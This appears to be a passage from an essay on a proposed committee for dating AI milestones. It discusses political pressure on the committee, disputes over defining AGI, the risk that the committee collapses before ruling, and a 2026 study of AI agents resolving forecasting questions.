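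Political and financial pressure is harder to answer. The NBER's committee controls no money, yet IBJ's *There's no U.S. recession until an obscure panel of 'eggheads' says it is so* said in 2022 that it "can expect harsh criticism" if it is slow to declare a recession under an unpopular president. An AI committee could face far worse if a contract like OpenAI's with Microsoft, or a tax on automated firms, depended on its ruling. The fixed January statement would at least prevent members from choosing a convenient moment to announce a date. But they would still have discretion over how to weigh the evidence, and they couldn't stop others from writing the committee's rulings into contracts. Where a lot of money is at stake, the parties would do better to rely on a numerical trigger than on the committee.

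Some critics would object that experts share no concept for a committee to date, since they could not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The committee would avoid that argument by never ruling on "AGI". People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether AI met a stated standard in remote work. Economists also disagree about how to define a recession, but most use the NBER's dates anyway. Still, if AI researchers ignored the four milestones and kept arguing about AGI, nobody might want the AI committee's dates, however careful they were.

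The AI committee might also not survive the event it is meant to date. A change large enough to automate all work could bring down universities, statistical agencies or governments, or make GDP a poor measure of what people value. The most dramatic growth would also have the shortest waiting time for confirmation, which reduces this risk somewhat. Keeping copies of the data and the preserved models in several countries would let a successor committee finish the work.

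Forecasts would still be biased, because the committee might collapse before it could rule. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a milestone doesn't happen by the deadline, a 45% chance that it happens and the committee survives, and a 15% chance that it happens and the committee collapses. The true probability of the milestone is 60%, but among the cases that get a ruling it is 45/85, or about 53%. A forecaster who cares only about scores should therefore answer 53%. The numerical fallback helps only if someone still publishes GDP figures.

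By the time most of these milestones arrive, AI systems may be better at judging the evidence than a committee of nine professors. They can already resolve ordinary forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and then research the answers. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, one with different instructions, judged each question, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent judged those on which they disagreed. An experienced forecaster checked 100 of the answers and found four errors.

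Two of the four errors were questions that the agents should have canceled, and deciding when to cancel is one of the hardest judgments for a dating body. The checker thought three of the 100 questions had no valid answer because the necessary data did not exist, in one case because of the US government shutdown. The agents canceled only one of the three. The Gemini agents on their own would have canceled none of the full 1,499 questions, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. An AI committee with the same habit would name a year too readily when it should answer "not yet" or "no single date".

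Newer models are probably more accurate, but there are other problems. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that seemed to have unambiguous answers, while an AI committee would deal largely with borderline cases. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions also disagreed with each other less often than with the third, so adding more copies would add fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. An AI judge might also be ruling on a milestone claimed by the company that built it. The committee could use systems from several developers to gather evidence, rerun the tests and look for mistakes in its reasoning. It could then publish the systems' disagreements along with its own decision. Human approval would add little once the members could no longer follow the evidence well enough to overrule those systems.
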